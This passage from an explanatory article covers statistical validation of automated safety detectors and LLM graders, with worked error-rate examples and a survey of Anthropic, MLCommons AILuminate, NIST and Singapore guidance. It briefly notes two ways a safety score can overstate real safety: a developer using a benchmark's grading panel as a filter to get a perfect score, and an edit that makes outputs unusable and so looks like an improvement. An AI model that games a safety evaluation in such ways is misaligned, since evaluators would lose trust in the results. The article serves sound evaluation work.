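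Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but Gemma's J was so low that the intervals became useless. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size by almost a factor of three. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labeled questions, which probably happened to favor Gemma more than the other questions did.

For mathematics, the shared correction was misleading even though the data didn't rule out that each judge had the same J for both models. The true difference between the models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and again neither interval included zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models with an interval, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe. Calculating that difference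 also requires labelled outputs from both models, which cancels much of the labelling saved by sharing.

These data concern correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no label. Qwen represented an existing model with human labels and Gemma a new model without any, which is a common situation in safety testing. A developer who validates a detector on the original model and then applies it to the edited one is taking the same shortcut.

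An edited model may resemble its original more than Gemma resembles Qwen, which would make the problem smaller. But developers edit a model to change the very outputs that the detector is meant to flag. Under the stricter rule in the *VisualErase* study, NudeNet wrongly flagged at least 13 percent of harmless images from one edited model and at least 80 percent from another.

Fiedler also derives the error that borrowed rates cause:

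**error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J**

Each change is the detector's value on the unlabeled model minus its value on the labeled one, and J is measured on the labeled model. On the exam questions, about three quarters of the answers were correct, so the change in sensitivity mattered most. When harm is rare, the change in specificity matters most. If our edited model had a true rate of 2.3 percent, and the detector had a J of 0.75 on the original model and a specificity two points lower on the edited one, the developer would report a corrected rate of 4.9 percent, which is 2.6 points too high.

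### Looking for collapse and using an unrelated detector

The simplest way to count collapsed outputs is to give the human labelers an "unusable" option for noise, repeated text and answers that make no sense. Suppose they choose it for half of the 400 non-flags in our audit. About 940 of the 2,000 outputs would then be unusable. The true rate would still be 2.3 percent of all outputs, but it would be 4.3 percent of the usable ones. Reporting both rates, along with the share of outputs that were unusable before the edit, lets readers see how much of an improvement came from the edit making outputs unusable.

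A second, unrelated detector is most useful for finding harmful outputs that the first one missed. Outputs that the first detector passed and the second flagged are a good place to look, and the evaluator can audit them as a separate group.

Suppose the second detector flags 60 of the 1,880 outputs that the first one passed. People label all 60 and find 8 harmful, then label 340 of the remaining 1,820 and find none. Adding the 36 harmful outputs estimated among the first detector's flags gives 44, or 2.2 percent of all outputs. By the rule of three, the outputs that both detectors passed could add at most about 16 more, or 0.8 percentage points. People still have to label some of these outputs, because any harm that both detectors miss will be among them.

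### What official and industry guidance asks for

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

Anthropic wrote *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* for researchers seeking grants to study how AI affects its users. It asks them to calibrate graders against labels from human experts, report how closely the two agree, consider grading with a different language model from the ones being tested, and read a sample of transcripts. It also warns against letting a model grade itself or closely related models.

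The procedure in this section goes further because it requires sensitivity and specificity instead of a single agreement figure, and requires them separately for each model. Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 test items for simple one-turn evaluations and 100 for longer conversations. If 1 percent of outputs are harmful, 1,000 items would produce about 10 harmful outputs, enough to see that a problem exists but too few to measure a detector's sensitivity well.

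Advice on how to write a grader's instructions is less settled. Anthropic suggests splitting a complex quality into several dimensions and grading each one pass or fail. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of instructing language models to grade open-ended answers, including answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. A single rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Breaking the criteria into smaller parts did consistently worse. The two recommendations don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic's concerns separate qualities and the paper's concerns a single score, but more detailed grading isn't necessarily more accurate. Dev and colleagues urge developers to validate their graders against subject experts before using them.

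MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses human validation on a large scale in *AILuminate* (2025), its general safety benchmark for chatbots. Three people label each response in a sample, and the majority label is used. The consortium uses these labels to train and check a panel of language models, which then grades the answers to 12,000 prompts. It keeps the makeup of the panel secret so that developers can't use the same panel as a filter and get a perfect score. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the panel's errors on their own outputs.

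The developers tuned the panel to miss as little harm as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms. They consider grading errors the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark, ahead of the choice of prompts and random variation in the answers. They use the panel's two error rates to calculate upper and lower limits for each score, and these limits can span several grades.

The tuning conflicts with the benchmark's top grade. A model earns "Excellent" only if the panel flags at most 0.1 percent of its answers. If the panel wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would have a flagged rate ten times that limit. Confirming a rate of 0.1 percent with human labels alone would take about 3,000 answers, none of them harmful.

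*AILuminate* also reports a pilot test of models that answer questions about images, in which no automatic evaluator accurately reproduced the human safety labels. Some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request, which is another reason to record unusable answers separately.

In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organizations to evaluate and document how well their metrics and testing processes work. NIST leaves each organization to decide how many labels to use and what error rates to accept.

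In 2025, Singapore's national AI institute led a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, with partners including Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Both an LLM judge and people assessed the answers, and the judge's reliability varied between languages. An evaluator auditing a multilingual model should therefore sample flagged and unflagged answers separately in each language.
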